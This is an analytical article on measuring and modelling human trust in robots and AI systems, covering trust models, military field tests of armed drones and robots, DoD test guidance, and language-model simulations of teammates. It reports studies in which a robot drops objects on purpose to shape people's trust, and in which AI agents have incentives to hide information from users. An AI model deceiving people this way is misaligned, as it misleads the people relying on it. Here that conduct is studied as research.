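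No real person took part in those runs. They show that higher trust can lower a team's score if people behave as the model predicts, so a rising trust score may not be a sign of success. Real people might respond differently to deliberate failures. Chen and colleagues assume that people do not expect the robot to deceive them, but a person who realised that it was dropping bottles on purpose might start to expect deception. A robot that could speak would do better to say that it often drops glasses, but this one could not speak.

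### Simulating whole teams

The table-clearing model covers one person and one robot for a few minutes. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, March 2026) models larger teams over about 33 simulated hours. An agent-based simulation gives each person or robot its own characteristics and rules, and the team's behaviour results from their interactions. In this one, people and robots move around a shared workspace and complete tasks. People gain or lose trust when they see a task succeed or fail nearby, and robots can also affect trust by communicating.

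Kalluri compared the simulation with a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which pooled correlations between people's trust in robots and factors that might affect it.

| Factor | Correlation with trust in the meta-analysis (95% interval) | Correlation in the simulation | Within the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's reliability | 0.60 (0.54 to 0.65) | 0.59 | Yes |
| Robot's transparency | 0.45 (0.37 to 0.52) | 0.38 | Yes |
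| Robot's communication | 0.45 (0.37 to 0.52) | 0.41 | Yes |
| Robot's warmth | 0.45 (0.37 to 0.52) | 0.34 | No |
| Person's expertise | 0.27 (0.17 to 0.36) | 0.14 | No |
| Person's general readiness to trust | 0.22 (0.14 to 0.30) | 0.15 | Yes |
| Person's time with robots | 0.22 (0.14 to 0.30) | 0.06 | No |
| Share of tasks done together | 0.27 (0.15 to 0.38) | 0.39 | No |

Four of the eight correlations fall within the published intervals, and the simulation ranks the factors in roughly the right order. This support is not fully independent, because Kalluri used the same meta-analysis to set the rates at which trust rises and falls. The rows for transparency, communication and warmth also share a single published figure for robot attributes in general, so a match on one of them is not a separate test of that factor.

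A correlation also depends on how widely the experimenter varies the factor. Kalluri varied each factor over its full range. If trust rises roughly linearly with reliability, halving the range would reduce the correlation from 0.59 to about 0.34, even if the simulated people stayed the same. A simulation can therefore match a published correlation and still be wrong about how much a given improvement in the robot would raise trust.

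The simulation did worse on the balance between losing and gaining trust. Kalluri takes a ratio of 1.50 from the meta-analysis, meaning that a failure lowers trust 1.5 times as much as a success raises it. In the simulation, the total trust lost was only 0.31 times the total gained. Kalluri argues that this extends the theory, because failures are rarer than successes when robots are reliable and people have chances to regain trust. But the rarity of failures can't be the whole explanation. Robots that succeed 30% of the time fail seven times for every three successes, so if those events alone changed trust, the ratio would be about 7 × 1.5 / 3 = 3.5. The simulation produced 0.53 for these robots, so something else in it, perhaps the robots' communication, must be raising trust a great deal.

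The same problem affects the results for whole teams. Kalluri ran five scenarios, each with five people and five robots, and measured trust on a scale from 0 to 100. Calibration error here is the absolute difference between trust and the robot's reliability.

| Scenario | Robot's reliability | Trust at the start | Trust at the end | Calibration error at the end | Tasks completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
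| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 50.8% |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | 52.1 | 63.8% |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | 8.9 | 50.9% |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | 33.2 | 33.4% |
| "Optimal" settings | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | 19.5 | 57.0% |

Kalluri emphasises that trust was highest with the worst robots and lowest with the best ones, and warns that trust does not always match performance. The warning is right, but most of this result comes from the trust levels the teams were given at the start. Teams with the worst robots started at 70 and gained three points, while teams with the best robots started at 20 and gained 18. A more worrying result is that simulated people came to trust a robot slightly more after it had failed at most of its tasks for 33 hours. In Lee and Moray's experiments, by contrast, continuing faults made trust fall until people had learned to work around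 them.

Even a perfect match with the averages would not show that the simulation can predict how trust will change in a new team. Suppose that after a robot fails, trust falls by 30 points in half of all teams and by 10 in the other half. A simulation in which every team loses 20 points would match the average but be wrong by 10 points for every team. Kalluri acknowledges that the comparison uses pooled results instead of particular experiments, that it can't fully validate how trust changes over time, and that a trial with real teams would be the strongest test. Guo and Yang's test, on people whose data weren't used to fit the model, is much closer to what a tester needs, although it covers only one task and one hour.

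### Can one number represent trust?

All these models simplify trust considerably by reducing it to a single number for each person. Lee and Moray found that a fault in one controller did not lower trust in other, independent controllers. Suppose the robot in the counting example earned its ten successes with bottles and then dropped a glass. A single pair of totals gives a trust level of 0.75 for everything. With separate totals for each type of object, trust would be 0.90 for bottles and 8/14 = 0.57 for glasses. A simulation using the single number would make people intervene too often when the robot handles bottles and too rarely when it handles glasses. Chen and colleagues agree that several dimensions might represent trust more accurately.

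People may also trust a machine for different reasons. In two experiments from 1996, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray found that people's trust ratings reflected mainly how competent they thought the automation was. They also found that trust rested at first on faith and only later on whether the machine seemed dependable and predictable. When Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. This disagreement makes it hard to decide which extra dimensions a model should have.

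One argument for using a single trust score is that each added dimension needs more data. A single score can also produce different behaviour in different situations. In Chen and colleagues' model, for example, the takeover rate depends much more on trust for the glass than for a bottle. A single score may be enough for a short test with one kind of task. If a robot is good at some jobs and bad at others, testers should at least keep separate totals for the jobs where a mistake would be serious.

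Differences in starting trust are easier to handle, provided that people keep watching the robot. If one person starts with totals of 8 and 2 and another with 2 and 8, their trust after ten successes is 0.90 and 0.60. After 100 successes, it is 0.98 and 0.93. But the wary person may take over before the robot can succeed, and then the gap remains. A simulation that counts successes the person never saw would make wary people gain trust far too quickly. Simulations also need a realistic mixture of people. Four of Guo and Yang's 39 participants almost never trusted the drones, but with so few people the true share could be from about 3% to 24%.

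The hardest objection to answer is that different models can explain the same behaviour. Chen and colleagues also fitted a model in which people's expectations of the robot never changed. Its log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit where higher is better, was −156.40, compared with −153.37 for the model with changing trust. The trust model has at least three more adjustable numbers, one for each type of object. Under the Akaike criterion, a common rule for comparing models, each extra number must raise the log-likelihood by at least one point to be worth including, so the improvement of 3.03 is barely enough to justify three. The takeover rates in the later trial are better evidence that experience matters, because people behaved differently when the robot presented the objects in a different order.

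Other models explain the same choices differently. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, model a preference for automatic or manual control that shifts over a series of decisions. Williams, in *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, treats trust and self-confidence as two hidden states that change together. If an operator stops taking over, trust may have risen or self-confidence may have fallen, and a record of takeovers can't show which.

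A tester who wants to know how often operators will take over from this robot can use any model that predicts this well, whatever causes the takeovers. The cause matters when someone wants to change the behaviour. If operators lack trust, showing them the robot's record may help. If they are overconfident in their own skill, they may need to see their own record. Testers can separate the two causes by asking operators to rate both their trust and their self-confidence, as Lee did, or by improving the robot in one group and making manual control harder in another.

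### Adding trust to a test simulation

A trust model has to exchange information with the rest of a simulation at every event. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) gives a suitable structure, in which the next level of trust depends on the incident the robot met, whether the person took over, and how well the robot performed. In a test simulation, this could work as follows:

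1. Before each run, the software draws a simulated operator from measurements of real people, with a starting level of trust, a weight for failures and a level of self-confidence.
2. The robot meets an incident and begins to respond.
3. A rule fitted to real decisions converts the operator's trust, self-confidence and workload into a probability of taking over, and the software draws the decision and the time it takes.
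4. The simulation works out what happens to the robot and its surroundings.
5. The software updates trust using only what the operator could have seen. If the operator took over, it does not count a success that the robot might have had.
6. The next incident begins with the new level of trust.

In a hypothetical test, a robot handles 95% of incidents correctly. Its operators start with totals of 8 successes and 2 failures, give each new failure the weight of four successes, and stop using the robot for good if their trust falls below 0.80. The first failure makes them stop unless at least 16 successes come before it. The chance of a failure in the first 16 incidents is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, so more than half of the operators abandon the robot. If the simulation instead fixed trust at its starting level of 0.80, every operator would keep using it.

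The result depends heavily on the weight given to a failure relative to a success. If a failure counts as only two successes, eight successes are enough to protect the robot, and 34% of operators abandon it in that early period instead of 56%. Testers should therefore measure this weight first. The sharp cut-off at 0.80 is also an assumption. Real operators would probably take over more often as trust fell, and some would try the robot again later.

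To validate the model on new operators, testers should make the robot fail early in some sessions and late in others, with the same number of failures in each. The counting model predicts more takeovers after an early failure, while a model with fixed trust predicts no difference. A language model simulating the operator would need to pass the same test.

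## AI-enabled weapons: measuring soldiers' trust in field tests

Guo and Yang tested their trust model on ratings from people who risked only a low score. A soldier who works with an armed robot could die or kill someone on their own side, so laboratory findings may not apply to soldiers. In 2023 the Pentagon's research and engineering office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop suitable measures. According to the university's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, there were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI. The centre works with all the armed services.

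The Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory, at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, handled the work on weapons. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the laboratory studied soldiers using two main weapons, a drone that drops munitions and a four-legged robot that carries a gun.

### Six events with soldiers

The laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry. The abstract by Mezzacappa and colleagues gives "over 80", apparently because it leaves out the demonstration and the live firing.

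| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they rated their trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned two missions with no robots, then with those expected by 2030 and by 2040 | After each scenario |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems and watched live drops | After each system |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought a mock enemy over three weeks; 11 were in a platoon that used the armed drone | In that platoon, before and after training, then after platoon and company missions |
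| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used the four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises | Before and after training, then after the exercises |
| Virtual experiment | 26 | Used simulated versions of both weapons | After using them |
| Live-fire event | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from the drone; 6 trained with the robot's gun | Before and after training, then after using the weapon |

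The soldiers at the table-top exercise had never used the weapons they were rating, so their ratings show what they expected. The drone platoon's ratings at the end of the force-on-force exercise drew on experience, because the platoon had by then operated the machine by day and night.

Researchers also lived alongside the soldiers for a month, starting before their training on the new equipment. They put audio recorders on commanders and operators, and cameras on operators' uniforms and on tripods. They recorded planning, fighting and the discussions afterwards. The recordings could show, for example, an operator repeatedly checking the drone's position, which the operator might forget to mention in a questionnaire that evening.

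The virtual experiment's designers took the terrain and scenarios from the earlier table-top exercise and added errors that operators and machines had made there and in the live exercises. This order is sensible because designers who start from recordings of real exercises are less likely to leave out parts of a real failure. Boeing's simulator trial of MCAS, for example, left out the alarms that accompany one. But a virtual experiment built this way covers only the failures that occurred during a few exercises.

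So far, Mezzacappa and colleagues have published their method but not most of their results. They give no trust scores for any event and no figures for how much soldiers relied on the simulated weapons, and they were still analysing the recordings in 2025. The live-fire event could have been the most informative, because the researchers assigned the 18 drone operators to three groups that experienced different levels of success, which could show whether trust follows performance. But the exercise ended when all three drones had broken, and the four-legged robot malfunctioned before two of its six operators could complete a round of practice.

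### What a questionnaire captures

A trust questionnaire records what people believe about a system and are willing to report. One example is the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which Wojton and colleagues published in 2020. People rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Four statements cover whether they understand what the system should do, what it can do, its limits and how it carries out tasks. The other five cover performance: whether the system helps them reach their goals, performs consistently, performs as it should, gives information they are comfortable relying on, and rarely surprises them.

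Wojton and colleagues tested the questionnaire on a group with military connections and a group of civilians. In both groups, the answers formed the same two clusters, and scores predicted people's answers to questions on related subjects. These results are decent evidence that the statements measure something coherent, but they do not show that a high score predicts what a soldier will do under fire.

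The two parts are more useful separately than together, because a soldier who knows the system well and considers it poor can have the same overall average as one who thinks fairly well of it without understanding it. For example, averages of 6 for understanding and 2 for performance give 3.8 over the nine statements, as do averages of 2 for understanding and 5.2 for performance.

Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, report more than 60 trust questionnaires, and they vary widely in quality. Some give a single score, which is enough to show whether a person trusts the system. Others measure several kinds of trust separately and can help explain why. Short questionnaires suit repeated use during a task, and long ones suit use before or after a mission. Either kind can tire people and lead them to answer carelessly.

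The Army laboratory wrote its own questionnaire because existing ones had been tried mainly on civilians and on young military personnel with little experience of soldiering. With advice from experts at the West Point military academy, it asked soldiers to compare the AI with a human "battle buddy" in tasks where a mistake could cost lives. These included staying concealed, avoiding friendly fire, covering a flank and carrying out a kill order without close supervision. Soldiers answered with ratings from 1 to 5, true-or-false choices and short explanations.

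The laboratory then checked the questionnaire with factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. The analysis found four groups. One concerned whether the machine works and follows the mission plan, another whether it is dangerous or negligent, and a third how it compares with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because its questions were favourable to the machine but the answers ran in the opposite direction to that expected. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, and partly blame confusing questions that covered two things at once.

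They deserve credit for publishing this result, the programme's main finding so far. The result also makes any trust scores from this version hard to interpret. The analysis is tentative because its data came from three events involving only 67 soldiers and more than one kind of machine.

### What soldiers do and what they know

Reliance is easier to observe than trust. Testers can record whether an operator accepts a proposed target, leaves the drone in automatic mode or takes manual control. Razin and Alexander recommend combining these records with questionnaires, because people can act on trust or distrust they are not aware of.

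In some experiments, robots guided people out of buildings in simulated but believable emergencies. People followed robots they had seen make mistakes, including mistakes that would have caused deaths in a real emergency. Some experiments suggest that people under stress will follow a robot even when they don't trust it or think it competent. They would give such a robot a low score on a questionnaire, and a tester who relied on that score would expect them to find their own way out. An operator overloaded with information can also end up relying on the machine.

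A simple rate of reliance can also be misleading. Suppose a drone proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are correct and 10 are wrong. One operator accepts the 90 correct targets and rejects the 10 wrong ones. Another accepts 80 correct targets and all 10 wrong ones, and rejects the other 10 correct ones. Both accept 90% of proposals, but the first makes no mistakes and the second makes 20, half of them attacks on the wrong target. As with the factory inspector, testers need to count wrong proposals accepted and correct proposals rejected separately.

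Testers who want to explain why an operator accepted a wrong target also need to know what the operator understood at the time. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) compares ways to measure this. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the tester stops a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks factual questions. A drone operator might have to say where the drone is, which vehicle it has marked as hostile, and whether it will reach the target before friendly troops do. These questions test perception, understanding and anticipation, in that order. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

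An alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the simulation running. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts the question when their workload allows. The score is the time taken to answer correctly. Pooled studies found that both methods were reliable and predicted performance about equally well.

Operational tests mostly use questionnaires instead, because they are easy to hand out after a mission. Their weakness is that people who missed a vehicle don't know they missed it. A pooled analysis found that one popular self-rating scale did not predict people's scores on factual questions, and critics say it mostly measures workload. Good performance doesn't prove awareness either, since an operator can make the right decision by luck.

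Factual questions are awkward in a field exercise because the tester can't freeze a platoon mid-attack and has to know the true position of everything to mark the answers. Green and colleagues suggest adding short, more controlled trials to a longer exercise, some of them in a simulator. They also propose using reports that soldiers already make. For example, if commanders ask for 50 facts about the enemy, testers could measure how many the unit reports, how accurately and how fast. This method would keep the exercise realistic, but nobody has yet validated it as a measure of situation awareness.

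Testers can record physiological signals, such as eye movements and heart rate, continuously and without interrupting the soldier. A review of studies found that both could help to assess situation awareness, but the link between bodily signals and mental states is still poorly understood. In the field, a soldier's heart may race because of enemy fire, a steep hill or distrust of the drone. The equipment is also expensive, and testers have to protect the health data they collect.

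### What the Pentagon asks testers to measure

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, sets requirements for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It lists human-machine measures without naming a method for each, but the methods described so far could cover several of them.

| What testers have to evaluate | One way to measure it |
|---|---|
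| How well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside its expected limits | Pause a simulation and ask what the system will do next, and why |
| Whether there is confidence between user and system | Combine a trust questionnaire with records of reliance |
| Whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time | Plant errors and record how many users catch, and how quickly |
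| How often the system does its tasks correctly, or does something unintended | Compare the system's logs with what really happened |

The list also covers usability, the instructions that users receive and the effectiveness of the person and machine together. The manual defines another item, "workload", as how much work the system can handle. A tester could therefore satisfy that item without measuring the operator's workload, although the manual elsewhere calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

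Section 5.4.3 of the Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook covers earlier, developmental tests. It advises testers to examine whether people and machines have clear roles and rules for handing over control, how well each perceives and anticipates the situation, and whether they share the right information in time. It also suggests measuring accuracy, response time and how closely the result matches the commander's intent, and checking whether performance holds up under stress, heavy workload and fatigue.

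The guidebook also matches the test to the person's role. If a person has to approve each action, testers should check that the screen supports an informed decision. If the person supervises and can step in, testers should check whether the machine detects problems and raises an alert, and whether the person responds effectively. If nobody can step in, testers should focus on whether the machine stays within the human's instructions. The second of these tests would have exposed both the late alert in the Uber crash, which came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator's failure to watch.

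According to Section 5.4.3, its methods assume that people respond fairly predictably, which may not be true under stress, and measures of trust and situation awareness need significant investment to validate. Neither this section nor the manual's list gives a pass mark or a minimum number of operators. Testers can therefore suit the test to the weapon, but two programmes could both report adequate human-machine teaming on very different evidence.

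### Is high trust a good result?

The Pentagon's 2022 responsible AI strategy lists soldiers' trust among its main aims. Razin and Alexander, who work in military testing, argue that testers should find out how much trust a system deserves rather than try to maximise it. They think contractors have an interest in making trust as high as possible.

Razin and Alexander's main example is the Patriot missile-defence system. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied airmen. The operators had time to examine the tracks and stop the attacks, but did not because their training had taught them to trust the system instead of questioning unusual information. Other causes contributed, and Razin and Alexander think that removing any one of them would have prevented the deaths.

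A trust questionnaire given to Patriot crews just before these incidents might have produced excellent scores, and nine successful interceptions would have seemed to justify them. But success against missiles did not show how often Patriot would mistake a friendly aircraft for one. Earlier tests had included only tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights, while there were tens of thousands of friendly flights during the war.

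A trust score can also rise without the weapon becoming any safer. Research suggests that people may trust a system more simply because it appears to explain itself, whether or not the explanation is accurate. A contractor could therefore raise the score just by adding a display of the system's reasons. Some people in the field doubt that trust can be measured, or that it is worth measuring.

Razin and Alexander reply that testers should measure trust so they can compare it with what the system can do. Too much trust leads operators to accept bad advice, while too little leads them to waste effort on work the machine does better. On this view, a fall in trust is a good result if a test has just shown soldiers a real weakness. The Patriot case supports measuring trust as well as being cautious about it, since a large gap between the crews' confidence and the evidence about friendly aircraft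 would have been a warning.

Testers have to compare operators' expectations with the weapon's actual performance separately for each situation. If a drone hits its target 90% of the time in calm weather and 60% of the time in strong wind, an operator who expects 75% in both will use it too reluctantly in calm weather and too readily in wind. Asking operators to predict the result before each drop would reveal this, and testers wouldn't have to treat a trust rating of 5 out of 7 as a probability.

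This reply is persuasive, but it depends on knowing the machine's true performance, which nobody yet knows for a prototype that breaks during its first live-fire event. Testers can still report what soldiers believe and do, but not whether their trust is calibrated.

### What 20 operators can show

Few soldiers are available for a test, and even fewer have trained on a new weapon. Suppose 20 operators each receive one wrong target proposal and 16 reject it. The observed rejection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with this result, runs from about 56% to 94%. The test is good evidence against a claim that operators catch 99% of wrong targets. It can't distinguish a rate of 60% from one of 90%, although operators would miss four times as many wrong targets at 60%.

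A perfect result leaves doubt as well. If all 20 operators reject the wrong target, the highest failure rate *p* that the test leaves plausible solves

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 14%.

So even after a perfect test, as many as one operator in seven might approve a wrong target.

A test with 20 people is much more useful for discovering common problems than rare ones. If a confusing screen misleads one operator in five, there is a 99% chance that it will mislead at least one of the 20. For a problem that affects one in 100, the chance is only 18%.

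Average trust scores are similarly imprecise. If 20 operators average 5 out of 7, with a typical spread (standard deviation) of 1.2 points, the true average probably lies between 4.4 and 5.6. Two separate groups of ten would have to differ by about 1.1 points before a tester could be reasonably confident of a real difference. Measuring the same 20 people before and after training can detect a smaller difference. If their individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, an average change of a little over 0.4 points is enough.

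People who are tested repeatedly learn the machine, the questionnaire and the tester's tricks, so they become less like the soldiers who will first receive the weapon. Members of one crew also influence each other. Suppose the 20 operators form five crews of four, and the correlation between crewmates' scores is 0.3. The test then estimates the average score about as precisely as a test of 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.3), or roughly 11, independent operators. Crews also need to be studied as units. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, applied measures of team trust to crews during live-fire gunnery at Fort Carson in 2020.

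When a prototype changes between events, fewer of the results can be compared. Suppose engineers redesign the screen after ten operators have used it, and the number who catch a wrong target rises from four in ten to eight in the next ten. Even if the redesign made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The Army laboratory's 114 soldiers also can't be treated as a single sample, because they used different machines at different events and the researchers adapted their methods as they went. If the 18 drone operators at the live-fire event were split equally, each level of performance had only six operators. If three of those six refused to use the drone again, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 88%.

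Rare failures are the hardest to study with so few people, even if testers plant them in a virtual experiment. Giving each of 20 operators ten wrong targets would produce 200 decisions, but the operators would soon start looking for the next one. A single wrong target late in a long session would surprise them more, but it would produce only 20 decisions.

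## DARPA's human-AI team project: operators simulated by language models

An operator can meet a new AI teammate for the first time only once, so testers with 20 trained operators can't try many versions of it on them. Through its Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams (EMHAT) programme, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is paying researchers to run the early trials with simulated people instead. According to DARPA's programme summary, *EMHAT*, the researchers are to use generative AI to produce a varied set of simulated teammates, so that they can study many human-AI teams on tasks resembling military ones. They are to measure how often a team completes its task compared with a baseline, and how the AI adapts to the simulated people.

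Researchers at the University of Notre Dame, William & Mary and Aptima, a US military contractor, have built a system for this called VirT-Lab. They call each simulated person a "human digital twin", though most twins represent a type of person, such as an agreeable medic, rather than a specific individual. A language model writes what each twin says and does, as in the simulated control-room crews of Xiao and colleagues. VirT-Lab's twins also move around a map and act on what they find.

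### Building a simulated rescuer

To simulate a medic on a search-and-rescue team, Volkova, Cassani and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI for Decision Advantage*, start with the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The software draws each score from a normal distribution and keeps the correlations found in real people, so an extraverted medic also tends to be open. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, turns the scores into a written profile, along with an age, profession and education. The medic has skills that teammates lack, and only the engineer can clear debris, so team members sometimes have to wait for one another.

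The medic has a memory of facts, skills and past experiences. The software searches it for the entries most relevant to the current situation and adds those to the instructions for the language model. Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents*, describe what happens next in VirT-Lab:

1. The software tells the medic where they are, what is around them, where they have been and how their last action turned out.
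2. The language model, writing as the medic, chooses to act, start a conversation or do nothing, and gives a reason.
3. A language model checks whether the action is possible. If it isn't, the medic has to choose again.
4. The software schedules the action and gives it a duration, so teammates can do other things in the meantime.
5. When the action is finished, the software updates the map and tells the others what happened.

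An AI teammate can join as another agent that sends messages and takes actions. *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned experiment that varies this agent's competence and transparency. A competent AI does its tasks correctly and on time, while a less competent one gives wrong information or fails to finish. A transparent AI explains each decision, while a less transparent one only announces it.

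### The rescue missions

Almutairi and colleagues compared their simulated rescuers with real people who had played a rescue game in Minecraft while software agents advised them. Teams of three had to find 35 victims. The medic stabilised the critical ones, the engineer cleared the way and the transporter carried victims to a hospital. The researchers simulated this mission 20 times, giving the rescuers high trust in their teammates in half the runs and low trust in the rest. Afterwards the simulated rescuers answered an adapted version of the real players' survey.

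Real players rated their teams higher than simulated players did on all six aspects of teamwork in the survey. The gap was largest for coordination and emerging leadership, and smallest for trust. The closer match on trust is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate, because the researchers had set the level of trust themselves and had used the real players' average traits and outcomes to build the simulated ones. The comparison also covers only team ratings, not whether players followed the advisers' suggestions.

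In another experiment, Almutairi and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. They ran each version three times on an easy map.

| Version of the system | Victims rescued, out of 35 | Time steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 35 | 731 |
| No messages between teammates | 35 | 718 |
| No memory | 35 | 1,062 |
| No scheduling of simultaneous actions | 20.7 | Over 2,000 |
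| No route guidance | 14 | Over 2,000 |

The team did just as well without talking, probably because, as Almutairi and colleagues suggest, the task was too simple to require communication. A test on this task could not show whether an AI teammate improves communication. The simulated rescuers also depended heavily on the software for directions. Real people find their way around a building by other means, so this simulation would be a poor test of an AI that helps a team navigate.

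The largest set of rescue experiments used about 700 runs, each with two simulated people and one AI agent. FAIS Lab's *VirT-Lab Project* (2025), a progress report from William & Mary, says that the AI's reliability and the simulated people's readiness to trust were critical to team dynamics and success. A reliable AI made communication more efficient, reduced mental load and helped leaders to emerge. These findings are plausible, but the report gives no effect sizes and no comparison with real teams. As in any constructive simulation, if the assumptions about how people behave are wrong, doing more runs won't correct them.

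Volkova and colleagues ran 64 simulations, varying the team members' skill and how much they cared about the team, and analysed the emotions in the messages. Engineers made their teams more fearful, while transporters reduced fear and increased joy. The researchers therefore recommend pairing engineers with transporters for stressful missions.

The researchers' own comparison with human messages weakens the advice about engineers, because the language model imitated that role worst. They plotted real and simulated messages on a map that puts similar messages close together. The simulated transporters' messages overlapped most with those of real people, and the simulated engineers' overlapped least.

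### Trust in conversation

Nguyen and colleagues describe what simulated people would have to reproduce for a study of trust to be useful. They have to start with different levels of trust and lose some after the machine makes a mistake, as in the trust models for human-robot teams. They should also tend to expect too much of an unfamiliar machine, and regain some trust after an apology, an explanation or better performance. Their trust has to change at realistic speeds, which differ from person to person.

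Researchers can measure the trust of a simulated person in three ways, each with its own difficulty:

- Self-reports come from questionnaires. A simulated person doesn't get tired of answering, but language models can be poor at numerical scales, and nobody knows how to simulate the different ways in which people understand a question.
- Interaction measures use patterns in messages, such as how steadily someone shares sensitive information with the AI. Many simulations record only the order of messages and not the time between them, so a long hesitation disappears.
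- Compliance measures count how often someone follows the AI's advice, which can differ from trust in simulated people as it does in real ones.

Nguyen and colleagues also identify experiments that they don't expect to work with simulated people. A language model has no senses or emotions, so it probably won't react as a person would to a robot's body, its human-like appearance or an upsetting breach of trust.

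The first simulations tested only conversation. Each of five language models wrote a rescue team's messages under three sets of instructions. The simplest set described the mission and the roles. The next added messages from a successful real team, and the last also included the mission's outcome and presented that team as an example to follow. Each combination of model and instructions produced 20 conversations of 100 turns, for 300 conversations in all.

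Every model wrote more positive messages than the real team did. GPT-4o-mini came closest once it had the extra material. The simulated people also rarely challenged authority. The small version of Llama 3.1 tested here sometimes misunderstood the task so badly that one character wrote the entire mission in a single reply.

GPT-4o-mini's improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the example messages came from the same mission that the researchers used as their standard of human behaviour. A model could get closer to that standard by copying its examples. One team's conversation also can't show how much real teams differ. The simulations did not measure trust directly. Nguyen and colleagues instead treated features of language such as joy and sadness as a stand-in for it. In earlier data from real teams, they had found that joyful messages went with more trust in the AI's recommendations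 and sad ones with less.

In the planned experiment, the researchers expect simulated people with a high readiness to trust to start with more trust and gain it more easily. They also expect a transparent AI to lose less trust. Both predictions are reasonable because they follow published research, but they are also an easy test for the simulation. A language model was probably trained on that research, so it could reproduce the direction of an effect without getting its size or timing right.

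### The same experiment with real people

The team's most informative test so far came later and was not about search and rescue. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same conversations with simulated and real people. In two scenarios, a job candidate negotiated a salary and start date with an AI hiring manager. In three others, the AI had a reason to hide something. For example, an AI sales agent could earn more by not mentioning that a product was unsuitable.

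The researchers gave each simulated person high or low extraversion and high or low agreeableness. They also varied the AI's warmth, expertise, adaptability, grasp of its partner's thinking, and transparency, which here meant showing the partner some of its internal reasoning. They report 2,000 simulated conversations, although ten for each combination of five scenarios, five AI settings and four personalities would make 1,000. The human experiment had 290 participants, recruited online.

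In the simulated job negotiations, the candidates' personalities had the most effect. Extraverted candidates were warmer, and agreeable ones got worse deals. With real candidates, the AI's qualities, especially its transparency, had more effect.

Part of this difference arises because only 25 of the 290 real participants were disagreeable, compared with half of the simulated people. Even if agreeableness changed a person's results by the same amount in both experiments, this imbalance means it would explain only about a third as much of the variation among the real people. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Extraversion was more evenly split (172 low and 118 high), and it did have moderate effects on real candidates.

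The results for transparency are harder to explain this way, because the researchers controlled it in both experiments. In the sales scenario, transparency lowered the scores for truthfulness, knowledge gained and financial benefit in simulated conversations, but raised all three in conversations with real people. A language model gave these scores in both cases. The real people found the transparent AI less truthful, perhaps because they could see that it had something to hide. The statistical method estimates the relative strength of effects but does not test their significance, so a single reversal could be due to chance.

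### What simulated people could be useful for

Testers could use simulated people to find situations worth examining, to choose between designs, or to predict what real operators will do. Each use requires more accuracy than the one before it.

Simulated people can produce useful test situations as long as they do things that real people might do. Suppose a simulated medic ignores a message, and the AI waits for a reply while a victim goes without help. Engineers can confirm that fault by examining the AI, no matter how rarely real medics ignore messages. In a study by Almutairi and colleagues, 12 people used VirT-Lab to create scenarios, and an experienced modeller said that what the system produced in ten minutes would have taken longer to code. Four scenarios were too complex to finish in the session. This is decent evidence that VirT-Lab makes scenarios quickly, but nobody in the study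 checked whether the scenarios revealed real faults in an AI.

Speed may also become a problem. Missions with five simulated people on the most complex maps took 12 hours on average, so 1,000 of them would take about 500 days if run one after another.

A simulation can exaggerate the differences between designs and still help testers choose, as long as it ranks the designs correctly. Cohen and colleagues cite an attempt to repeat 156 psychology experiments with language models, which reproduced 73–81% of the main effects but made them two to three times too large. If a new display raises real teams' success rate by 5 percentage points and simulated teams' by 12, a tester would still choose the right display. The sales scenario is a more serious failure because hiding the AI's reasoning scored better in simulation, but showing it scored better on the same measures in real conversations. Simulated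 and real results agreed better in another scenario, where an AI health representative had a reason to play down travel restrictions. Rankings from simulated people should therefore be checked with real people, at least for each new kind of task.

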